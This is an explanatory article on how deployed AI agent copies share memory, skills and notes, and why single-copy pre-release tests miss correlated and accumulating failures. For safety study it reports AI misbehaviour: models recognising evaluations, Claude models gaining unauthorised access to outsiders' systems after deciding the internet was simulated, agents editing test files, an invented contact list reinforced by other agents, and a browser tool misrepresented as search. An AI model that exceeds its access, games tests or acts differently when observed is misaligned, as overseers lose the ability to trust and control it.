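# Runtime knowledge sharing between deployed model copies and the limits of per-instance testing

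## How running copies of one model share what they learn

Runtime knowledge sharing occurs when running copies of an AI model pass information to one another after the developer has released the model. One copy writes text, files or code that another copy reads later, and the model itself does not change. Several large software companies offered products that do this by the end of 2026. The practice matters for safety because developers mostly test a model one fresh copy at a time, and a copy that has read what many others wrote may not behave like a fresh one.

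### Weights, context and copies

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it continues the text. (DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model used in one of the experiments below, has 671 billion of them.) When someone uses the model, it works from its *context*, which consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, and the text of any files or web pages it has opened. The model uses the weights and the whole context to compute probabilities for the next piece of text. The surrounding software picks one piece, adds it to the context, and repeats the step. Using the model doesn't change the weights, but the context is different each time.

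Two copies with identical weights can behave quite differently if they are given different text. If one is told that a project indents its code with tabs, it will most likely use tabs, while the other follows whatever habit it learned in training. The same applies to a line about which of two tools tends to crash, or where a company keeps its test data. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the deliberate use of this effect context adaptation. It appeals to developers because people can read and edit the text, and because it takes effect at once, usually costs less than changing the weights, and can be moved from one model to another.

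A *copy*, or instance, is one running process of a model, with its own context. Many copies can share the same weights. A *session* is one copy's work on one task or conversation. Most of the copies discussed here are *agents*, models that run in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line and act over many steps. *Shared state* is any information outside the weights that one copy can leave and another can pick up. A *shared store* is shared state built for this purpose, such as a memory bank or a notes folder. A *fleet* is all the copies that can read from or write to the same shared state, directly or through other copies. Developers also retrain models on records of past use, but this isn't runtime sharing because it produces new weights and, in effect, a new model.

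### One note, from writing to reading

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe sharing with three functions, and most of the systems in this section fit them. Let $S_t$ be the shared state at step $t$. A user $u_t$ sends a request $x_t$, and the agent returns an output $y_t$ and perhaps takes some actions $a_t$, such as running a database query. A write function $W$ then updates the state:

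$$S_{t+1} = W(S_t, u_t, x_t, y_t, a_t)$$

When a later request arrives, at step $t'$, a read function $R$ selects the part of the state that the copy will see:

$$z_{t'} = R(S_{t'}, u_{t'}, x_{t'})$$

The agent function $f$, which contains the fixed weights, does the rest:

$$(y_{t'}, a_{t'}) = f(u_{t'}, x_{t'}, z_{t'})$$

The steps inside $W$ make up the *write path*, and the steps inside $R$ the *read path*.

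Their example is a note about the phrase "last year". Suppose several colleagues are asking one agent about a clinical database on 10 March 2026. User B asks for last year's figure, explaining that this means the past twelve months. The copy answers correctly, and $W$ stores the exchange, including B's explanation. Later, user C asks the same question without explaining the phrase. $R$ compares C's words with the stored records, finds that B's record is a close match, and places it in $z$. Using C's request and B's record, $f$ gives the figure for March 2025 to March 2026, but C wanted the calendar year 2025. With an empty $z$, the same $f$ would have given C the right figure.

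No component failed here. B's definition was correct for B, but the store kept it without recording that it was meant for B. Training shaped only $f$. The system's builders choose $W$ and $R$, and their choices vary widely.

### The channels

The simplest way for copies to share what they learn is through a shared folder. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, each session starts with a fresh context, and what the agent has built up is lost when the session ends. To preserve information, a developer can attach a memory store, which Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes as a collection of text documents that appears as a directory inside the session's workspace. A few lines in the system prompt give the directory's location, and the copy reads and writes the documents with its ordinary file tools. Writes stay in sync across all sessions that share the store,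 so one copy can read a note from another that is still running. Sessions can read and write by default, but the developer can restrict them. A store holds up to 10,000 memories, a session can attach up to eight stores, and a memory lasts until somebody deletes or replaces it.

Here the copy does part of the reading function's job by deciding which files to open. In many other stores, a program selects the entries. It turns the new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the entries with the nearest embeddings and pastes them into the context. The simplest arrangement is one long conversation shared by all users. One of the two systems that Yang and colleagues studied works this way in a Slack workspace, where the agent's context includes the full history of all users' messages.

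A store may hold raw records, but developers increasingly have the model distil lessons first. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, one model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector extracts what helped or hurt from the attempt, and the Curator turns this into short entries, which ordinary code merges into a growing list. Each entry has counters for how often the model marked it helpful or harmful in later attempts. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler way of adding entries. A model call judges whether an attempt succeeded, a further step writes lessons from both successes and failures, and the system appends them to the bank. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on one set of shopping tasks, but the success rate hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges between 70% and 90% accurate.

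A *skill* is a file of instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with a script attached, which an agent loads when the task comes up. Skills can spread across a fleet without the copies communicating directly. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested *SkillClaw*, a system from Alibaba, by simulating eight users over six days. Each day, the system collected records of the users' sessions with their agents. An agent called the evolver then grouped the sessions by skill, compared the successful ones with the failures, and revised the skill, wrote a new one or made no change. At night, idle machines ran the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and every agent received the better version the next morning. A skill stays in use until a better one replaces it, and users do nothing beyond their normal work.

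A system can also merge what its copies have recorded. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a background job, called dreaming, that takes an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past session transcripts, and writes a new store that combines duplicates, replaces stale entries and adds patterns found across the sessions. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced the feature, also describes a setting in which dreaming updates memory automatically. Either way, later copies may read a sentence that the job assembled from dozens of sessions and that no working copy wrote.

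Summaries lose information. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out that a mistaken conclusion can survive in a summary after the material behind it has gone. Zhang and colleagues found a cruder failure in an older memory method that had the model rewrite all its notes at every step. At step 60 the notes ran to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the agent scored 66.7% on its tasks. At step 61 the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no notes. Their own method therefore makes small edits and never rewrites the whole list.

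The word "cache" covers two unrelated things. One is a key-value cache, which stores the intermediate values a model computes for each token of a prompt so that the next request with the same opening can skip the work. When Zhang and colleagues ran their agents on GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's interface, 91.8% of input tokens came from such a cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. This kind of cache doesn't pass new information between copies, because the second copy receives values it would otherwise have computed from text already in its own context.

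An answer cache stores finished work. When a new request is similar enough to an old one, the software returns the old answer or shows it to the model copy as a worked example. The clinical agent in *No Attacker Needed* uses worked examples, with each record holding a question, the background knowledge for it and the code that solved it. An answer cache is shared state because one user's result can reach another user for as long as the operator keeps the record.

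Copies also share what they learn through the ordinary files they work on. Coding agents read instruction files such as AGENTS.md, where people record a project's conventions, and some agents, including Claude Code, also keep their own notes. AAIF warns against storing the two together without labels, because an agent's guess can then be treated as an approved rule. In Anthropic's May 2026 release, a lead agent can divide a job among specialist agents that work in parallel on a shared filesystem. Other copies can read anything these agents leave there, including code comments, for as long as the project lasts. Copies can share information through almost any place they can write to, even if nobody intended it as memory. For example, in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI test used a package cache as a message board.

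A checkpoint, which developers often call memory, saves the state of a paused job, such as one waiting for a manager's approval, so that the same job can resume. It need not influence any other job, so checkpoints are mostly not a way for copies to share what they learn.

### Products in 2026

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* presents memory stores as designed to help agents improve over sessions and share what they learn with each other. Memory stores are in public beta, and the dreaming feature is still a research preview.

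Tencent has gone further by letting agents on different platforms share a memory. Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) announced the product, Team Memory, in August. It stores a team's past conversations, documents that it reworks into a wiki, a map of the team's code, and skills from jobs that went well. Agents that can draw on it include Tencent's own CodeBuddy, the open-source OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code. A fleet can therefore contain models from rival companies, and a lesson from one may end up in the context of another. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, reports that new material stays private until somebody chooses to share it. Kerner also found nothing in Tencent's documentation on how to correct or expire a wrong fact once other agents have read and reused it.

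Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, announced Agent Memory on 3 December 2026. It captures new information from interactions between agents, employees and customers. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) describes an example in which a customer tells a sales agent that the company plans to expand into Europe, and a marketing agent can later use that information.

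A system can have long-term memory without sharing it across a large fleet. Oracle's *Long-Term Memory Support for Agents* describes a background process that writes notes at intervals through the day, much like the summaries above. The system keeps these notes separately for each user and each agent, so a person's earlier sessions can inform that person's later ones but not a colleague's.

### What developers gain

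In Anthropic's two announcements, customers report large gains, but the figures are hard to evaluate because none comes with a description of the tasks. The Japanese firm Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, and the document company Wisedocs credits it with checks that run 30% faster. The legal AI company Harvey reports that dreaming raised completion rates about sixfold in its own tests. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, Harvey's agents must have been finishing at most about one task in six without dreaming.

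Controlled experiments show smaller but more trustworthy gains. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps in which an agent completes errands by writing code. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without notes and 57.2% with notes from practice tasks. Nobody had supplied the right answers, and the notes drew only on whether the code ran and what it returned. When the notes kept growing during the test, the average rose to 59.5%.

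Ouyang and colleagues found gains of 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, across three models from Google and Anthropic. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0% to 57.4%. The agents also needed fewer steps. On WebArena, the saving was generally larger in successful attempts, so it didn't come only from ending failing attempts sooner. Adding notes from failures to notes from successes raised the score on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

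In both of these studies, knowledge passes only from an agent's earlier tasks to its later ones. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured what different users' agents gain from one another. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of actions on real websites, the four models tested averaged 36.0% of steps correct with no memory, 43.3% with notes from the user's own history, and 46.5% with lessons from other users added. Most of the gain therefore came from the user's own history. Sharing added about three points under conditions that favoured it, since the researchers had removed any experience of the same website from that history. On a second benchmark, of personal errands such as deliveries and travel, sharing added about 1.8 points. Sharing other users' preferences as well as their lessons lowered average success on all four models, compared with sharing the lessons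 alone.

Notes made with one model can also help a different model. In *EpiCon* (2026), an agent built a bank of notes using one company's model. With no further updates, the bank raised another company's model's score on a visual mathematics test from 25.8% to 33.0%.

The newest evidence suggests that better models will not outgrow their dependence on notes, at least when the notes hold facts that a model cannot work out. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models, and some of its final tasks depended on something from an earlier task. Agents succeeded in 3–10% of these final tasks without the earlier task, and in 97–100% when the conversation included valid experience of the same kind of task. Success was far lower when that experience was out of date.

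In two benchmarks, agents benefited from curated skill files but not from those they wrote themselves. In *SkillsBench* (2026), curated skills added between 18.2 and 24.8 points, while self-written skills lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skills. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports a similar but less drastic split for financial work. Curated skills raised the mean score from 0.366 to 0.528, while self-written skills raised it to 0.371, which is indistinguishable from the score without skills.

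This result probably differs from *ReasoningBank*'s because the writer had different information to work from. In *SkillsBench*, the writing session was instructed to produce a skill without attempting the task, so it had no experience to pass on. The finance experiments of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. Without correct answers to learn from, accuracy at labelling terms in company reports fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, though accuracy on financial calculations still rose from 67.5% to 78.5%. Notes seem to help when they draw on feedback from outside the model, such as the result of running a program or a person's check.

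When that condition is met, a developer can gain several points, sometimes more than ten, from a folder of text without a training run, which helps explain why companies build these systems.

### What happens before release

Before deploying a new model, a developer runs a *pre-deployment evaluation*, a set of tasks that measures what the model can do, including things that would be dangerous if misused, and how it behaves under instructions or temptations that might lead it to misbehave. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to use. Much of the evaluation consists of *per-instance tests*, which run single copies and score each run separately. Each run begins from a *clean state*, a context and memory holding nothing from earlier sessions. In the notation above, such a test measures $f$ with $z$ empty, whereas a deployed copy runs $f$ with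 whatever $R$ returns at the time.

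## What a test of a single copy assumes

Suppose a developer runs a new model 3,000 times, each time from a clean state, and the model never does the thing the developer is worried about. The developer then releases it. To get from "the tested copies behaved well" to "the deployment will behave well", the developer needs four premises:

- The tested copies were in states that resemble those of deployed copies.
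- Runs fail independently, so one copy's failure makes another's no more likely.
- The model goes on behaving the same way for as long as the deployment lasts.
- The total harm is the sum of the harms that single runs would do on their own.

All four assumptions can be false even for a model whose copies share nothing, but sharing adds a new way for each to be false. Let $h(x, z)$ be the probability that a copy does harm when it gets request $x$ and reads material $z$ from shared state. A per-instance test estimates the average of $h(x, \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means that the copy reads nothing from shared state.

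### Clean states and used ones

If each run fails with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to published safety benchmarks. For a model that passes all 520 harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set, the bound is 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Lowering that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 requests, or about 300,000 for a model that fails once in 100,000.

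But these bounds hold only for the kind of run in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless something links the distributions of test and deployment runs. The proof is a case in which all the harm sits in a region that the test almost never visits and the deployment almost never leaves. Shared memory comes close to that case, because a clean-state test never includes notes from earlier sessions, while a copy attached to a busy store has them nearly every time it runs. *Momento* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of work that stretches over several sessions, criticises many existing agent benchmarks for evaluating a single session and ignoring what real agents carry over from earlier ones.

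*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, tested how much earlier use changes a copy's performance. The researchers took two standard benchmarks and removed the reset between tasks. A single copy worked through up to 20 errands on a simulated smartphone, or up to 40 issues from a real code repository, and kept its conversation and its own files throughout. The researchers compared each result with that of a copy that had started the same task fresh. On average, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 stayed within 1.7 percentage points of its fresh score and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 within 0.3, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points.

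The models' results became less consistent, which the averages don't show. The researchers ran every task three or five times and measured the share of tasks a model solved every time. That share fell in eight of nine combinations of model and task set. GPT-5.4's average on the coding issues changed by only 0.2 points, but the share it solved every time fell by 7.6 points.

One copy wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in its folder, and the copy reused it in later tasks with the limit still in place and unchecked. Across 1,574 runs, copies whose scripts had a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for copies whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The researchers did not assign the scripts, so this is a correlation. DeepSeek v4 Pro edited existing test files 542 times when it worked through the coding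 issues in sequence, compared with 56 times when it started each one fresh.

In these experiments, a copy inherited only what it had left behind itself. But it makes no difference to the model who wrote $z$, so the same limit applies to a copy that finds the same script in a shared folder. The experiments mainly measured task success, so they are not a sound basis for estimating a rate of misconduct. They do show that $h(x, \varnothing)$ and $h(x, z)$ can differ on identical tasks with identical weights, and that an average score may not reveal the difference.

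### One note and a million runs

A test of 3,000 runs has a 97% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. If the runs are independent, a deployment of a million runs will produce about ten such failures, and the number is fairly predictable, falling between 4 and 17 in more than 97% of such deployments.

Now suppose that every run reads the same note. There is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the note goes bad before deployment begins, and if it does, every run fails. The expected number of failures is still ten.

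| | Independent runs | One shared note |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 3,162 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.005% | 99.999% |
| Chance of a million failures | practically zero | 0.001% |

If each failure costs somebody a refund, a large company might treat the two cases as equivalent. If the failures are deleted records or leaked files, a million at once is far worse than ten a year for a hundred thousand years, because nobody has the capacity to repair that many together. Experience is also a poor guide when the failures would come all at once. If a thousand separate fleets had this defect, there would be a 99% chance that none of them saw a single failure in its million runs. A million failures is an upper limit, because a real fleet's runs don't all happen at once, and someone may notice the first few hundred bad ones and delete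 the note.

The same assumption of independence sits inside the more careful methods for reasoning from small tests to large deployments. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each test query draws out a bad response, even when a single try would usually look fine, and extrapolated from the most dangerous queries to much larger numbers. Forecasting the risk among 90,000 queries from 900, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. They state their assumptions openly. The test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the chance of at least one bad response in $n$ queries is

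$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ depends only on query $i$. In a fleet it also depends on what the copy reads, and so on the queries that came before. A product can still give the right answer, but each factor must then be the chance that run $i$ goes well given everything that earlier runs have written. Clean runs contain no information about those conditional chances.

### How much a thousand runs are worth

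A tester who attaches one store to many copies runs into the same problem. Let $r$ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs on the store, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single outcome. The variance of the average over $n$ runs is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)r]$$

Independent runs would give $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative about the average:

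$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.05$, ten runs count as about 7, a hundred as 17 and a thousand as 20. Ten thousand also count as 20, because the formula has a ceiling of $1/r$. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with people comparing chatbot answers, gives the formula the other way round, as the number of observations needed for an effective size of $n_0$:

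$$n = \frac{n_0(1-r)}{1-n_0 r}$$

At $r = 0.05$, an effective size of 19 takes 361 runs, and no number of runs is enough for 20.

The value 0.05 is an illustration, and the figure for a real store could be higher or lower. For rare failures, it represents a strong dependence. If single runs fail once in 1,000 and $r$ is 0.05, a run that shares a store with a failed run has about a 5% chance of failing, which is about 51 times the ordinary rate.

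The tester can recover most of the lost information by using more stores. A thousand runs spread over a hundred independent stores, ten to each, give about as much information as 690 independent runs. The number of separate histories therefore matters more than the number of runs, but histories take more resources to produce.

Kaur warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ straight into the rule for zero failures gives only a rough approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from one cluster of runs to another. For a thousand runs on one store with no failures and $r = 0.05$, the approximation gives an upper bound of 14% and the beta-binomial model gives about 4%. Treating the runs as independent would give 0.3%, which is too low by a factor of more than ten on either calculation.

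Runs can also be correlated when no memory connects them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) identifies runs launched together as the most likely violation of independence in agent evaluations, since they share infrastructure and may make nearly the same choices. Copies also share blind spots because they share weights. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) set up 18,000 jobs in which one agent hands its work to another. When both agents were copies of one Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the jobs where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures.

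Those pairs were working on the same job, however. Across separate jobs, Bhardwaj and colleagues found outcomes close to independent. The largest design effect, which is the denominator in the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$, was 1.15, compared with about 51 in the example of a thousand runs on one store. So independence may be a reasonable assumption for well-run clean tests on different tasks. A shared note can undo it by giving copies on unrelated tasks the same mistaken premise. Because the copies have the same weights, they are then likely to react to that premise in the same way. Kaur's definition of an independent repetition requires "no shared state", but products like Team Memory are designed to share state between copies.

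### Behaviour over time

For a model without memory, the premise that behaviour stays the same is nearly true, because the weights don't change after release and only the mix of requests can shift. When copies share knowledge, $z$ can shift as well. SkillClaw's agents could start each morning with a revised skill, so the system tested on Monday could differ from the one running on Friday.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) finds that even benchmarks built for agent memory mostly measure how well the memory works at one point in time. They also leave out events such as an operator moving the memory store to new software or replacing the model that uses it. A new model can therefore pass its tests with an empty store and then be deployed with one full of its predecessor's notes.

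Company risk reports can have the same gap. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, urges Anthropic to discuss in its overall assessment whether a model's motivations remain stable, because that assessment implicitly treats the motivations at the start of a deployment as representative of the whole. How much behaviour changes as a store fills up has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

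### Adding up the harm

The last premise lets a developer estimate total harm by multiplying the average harm per run by the number of runs. It fails when runs that are harmless individually cause harm together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system.

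In mid-2025 four of the agents were organising an event, and OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

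A per-instance test would have recorded one invented fact and perhaps one pointless empty file. It would have missed the four days, which resulted from one copy's output becoming another's evidence. Reid and colleagues conclude that agents that are safe individually don't necessarily make a safe system, and they recommend testing the assembled system over many rounds. They say this is hard because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat every test.

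Multiplying the clean failure rate by the number of copies can also overstate the damage. If the first copy to hit a broken tool leaves a warning, the next thousand copies can avoid the tool. Whether sharing increases or reduces the total damage depends on whether harmful or helpful entries reach more copies. For harmful behaviour, that spread depends partly on its reproduction number, the average number of further copies that each affected copy affects.

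### Limits that have nothing to do with sharing

Some of the trouble with pre-release tests would remain if every copy ran alone for ever, and it would be a mistake to blame it on shared memory. One source of it is unfamiliar inputs. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real requests to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. (The real requests were ordinary ones, so this says little about how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.)

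Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked where transcripts came from, it labelled almost 100% of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but gave that label to only 5.4% of real traffic. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, whether or not it has a memory.

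A review that Anthropic published in September 2026 covers four incidents in which Claude models, during cybersecurity exercises, gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In every run a single copy worked in isolation, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with others. Anthropic faulted the models for recklessness in pursuing the task and for biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, usually by concluding that the real internet was a simulation.

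Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal a risk of misconduct this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within bounds. When Anthropic later built simulated exercises like this, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably inflated, for two reasons. Its automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that took harmful actions believed at least part of the situation was fake, which was true in these exercises.

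Even if the observed rate is discounted heavily, the fault shows up too often for a lack of runs to explain why the audits missed it. A few dozen runs of the right test would have been enough to find it, while three thousand more runs of the old tests would not have helped. Anthropic had also seen a faint signal when it trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within normal run-to-run variation, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

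A developer can repair a gap like this by adding the missing situation to a per-instance test, as Anthropic has done. The company still describes catching every failure before release as "an unsolved problem", and it is adding tests with several agents, tasks that run for thousands of turns, and impossible tasks. Sharing makes the older limits more serious because a copy that meets a strange situation may record a bad way of dealing with it, and the situation then in effect reaches every copy that later reads the record. Without sharing, it would affect only the copy that met it.

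### Attaching a memory and testing again

If the problem is an empty $z$, a tester could fill it, and suitable test designs already exist. *PAST-Bench* (2026) runs matched pairs with the same model, prompt, tools and limits, but only one run in each pair can access state retained from earlier sessions. Any consistent difference between the two runs therefore comes from that state.

Such a test can measure susceptibility, the probability $s$ that a copy adopts a harmful course once it has been exposed to it. The tester writes a bad note, puts it in the store and counts how many copies follow it. To turn this into a failure rate, the tester also needs the probability $e$ that a deployed copy will meet such a note:

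$$P(\text{failure}) = e\,s + (1-e)\,p_0$$

where $p_0$ is the failure rate without exposure. If $p_0$ is 1 in 100,000, $s$ is 40% and one copy in 1,000 meets a bad note, the deployed rate is about 41 times the clean one. If one copy in ten million meets such a note, the two rates are practically equal. The test supplies $s$, but $e$ depends on the history of the store.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that a developer may be able to build a synthetic memory bank as large as the real one and still be unable to reproduce that history, which includes a long chain of causes and cumulative selection among the memories. The essay is about values that spread through memory, which a later section covers, but the point applies to any kind of entry.

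A hypothetical example shows why selection matters so much. Suppose one note in 100,000 survives every clean-up of the store, perhaps because it is short, confident and often read, while each clean-up discards half of the other notes. After ten clean-ups, the durable notes make up 1% of the store, and after seventeen they make up more than half. A tester who generates a store of the same size all at once will find one such note in 100,000 and conclude that copies rarely encounter them. Adding more newly generated notes won't correct this, because they haven't been through the clean-ups either.

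This objection is strong against a single memory test before release but much weaker against testing with memory in general. It assumes a long history. If an operator empties the store every month, a tester has to simulate only a month. Redwood Research itself suggests periodic deletion, several independent memory banks and repeated audits during deployment. In its essay, it also described the spread of misaligned values as speculative, with no clear examples to study at the time. For ordinary errors, the practical question is how much history a tester can get without simulating it.

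Testers could draw on the shared stores that already exist. OpenAI has tried something similar with conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues removed the last reply from real conversations with an older model and had a candidate model write a new one. They then measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared them with the rates after release. For kinds whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a comparison was possible, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed traffic as a test, almost the same as for real traffic.

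The forecasts varied in accuracy. For GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, and one was 21 times too low. That forecast was for how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error: differences between the replay software and the live system (fidelity), and differences between the old conversations and those people will have with the new model (prefix shift). Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

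A developer could do the same with memory by taking a snapshot of a real store, with its owner's permission, and giving it to copies of the candidate model along with real requests. The snapshot would already reflect the selection that Redwood Research says nobody can simulate. The developer could also estimate $r$ by replaying many requests on each of many stores, and $e$ by counting the harmful entries among those the copies retrieve. Agents are harder to replay than chats because their tools act on files and websites that change, but OpenAI has made progress on that too. It had a second model simulate the tools, using the original code repository and records of past tool calls, and a program that tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones did no better than chance.

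Replay would still miss rare entries. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and for stores the sample size is the number of separate histories, which will be far smaller than the number of messages. Prefix shift could also be worse for stores than for conversations. Williams and colleagues regenerate a single reply and hold everything before it fixed, so the new model never responds to its own earlier output. In a store, the new model's notes gradually replace the old model's, and each one influences what later copies write. The snapshot is therefore most accurate for the first sessions after release and becomes less accurate as the new model's notes accumulate, unless the developer repeats the replay with new snapshots.

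## Ordinary errors that pass from one user to another

*Contamination* is the harm that results when a copy reuses information from one session in another where it doesn't hold, with no attacker involved. The note about "last year" was an example. Yang and colleagues study contamination between different users' sessions. The entry is correct for the user whose session produced it, but a copy later acts on it for another user, who gets a worse result.

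A plain mistake is wrong everywhere, including in the session that produced it. If a stored query adds up the wrong column, anybody who checks it against the database can find the fault. A contaminating entry can pass that check because nothing in it is false, and a filter that looks for malicious instructions won't catch it either. (Entries that somebody crafted to do harm come in a later section, as do facts that have changed since a copy stored them.)

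One entry can cause both a privacy leak, which harms the person whose information gets out, and contamination, which harms the person who receives it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which a pooled store returned one user's entries to another, and dividing the store by user prevented this. Dividing the store would also prevent contamination between users, but then they would learn nothing from one another.

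### Thirty-four reasonable requests

Yang and colleagues tested two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran EHRAgent, the clinical agent that reuses past questions and their code as worked examples, on two databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. They ran the Slack agent in a simulated workspace.

The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand, 11 for MIMIC-III, 14 for eICU and 9 for Slack. Each is a request that makes sense for the person making it, such as rounding a cost to the nearest dollar for a report. They matched each convention with up to three benchmark tasks on a related subject, keeping only tasks that the agent completed correctly without it. If $S$ is the store before the session that introduces the convention and $S^+$ the store after it, they compared

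$$f(u, x, R(S, u, x)) \quad \text{with} \quad f(u, x, R(S^+, u, x))$$

The two sides of each pairing differ only in the extra entry. The researchers ran each pairing three times. The contamination rate is the share of runs whose output changed because of the entry.

In one MIMIC-III case, a user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and adds that, for a clinical dashboard, microbiology cultures should count as lab tests. The agent writes code that searches both the microbiology and lab tables, and the system stores the question with the code. Later, another user asks for the five most frequent lab tests without mentioning cultures. The right answer is chloride, creatinine, potassium, sodium and hematocrit. But because the new question closely matches the old one, the system gives the model copy the old record as a worked example. The copy reuses the stored code and returns a list that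 includes cultures.

Yang and colleagues sort the conventions by what carries over to the later user:

| Type | What carries over | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The meaning of a term | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Transformation | A way of rounding, filtering or formatting | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Procedural | A way of doing the task | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All | | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

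The lab-test case is semantic, as is a case from Slack in which one user accepts the agent's explanation that the #general channel is for official announcements. Another user then asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is #general, but the agent posts it in #random, where it reaches half as many people. In a procedural case, one user approves of leaving out messages with links when counting activity, since these are usually automated. The agent then leaves them out when another user asks for a ranking by total messages.

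Transformation conventions did less damage on Slack, probably because a formatting habit seldom makes a text message wrong. One, for example, only added an unrequested "Action item:" line to a summary. However, the comparison between types is weak because each figure comes from three to seven conventions.

### What the rates measure

EHRAgent's memory bank held four entries before the source session and five after it, and the agent retrieved the best four for each question. Because the researchers had also chosen related tasks, the copy was almost certain to retrieve the contaminating entry. The 57–71% figure therefore approximates susceptibility ($s$) and does not estimate $e$, the chance that a deployed copy encounters such an entry.

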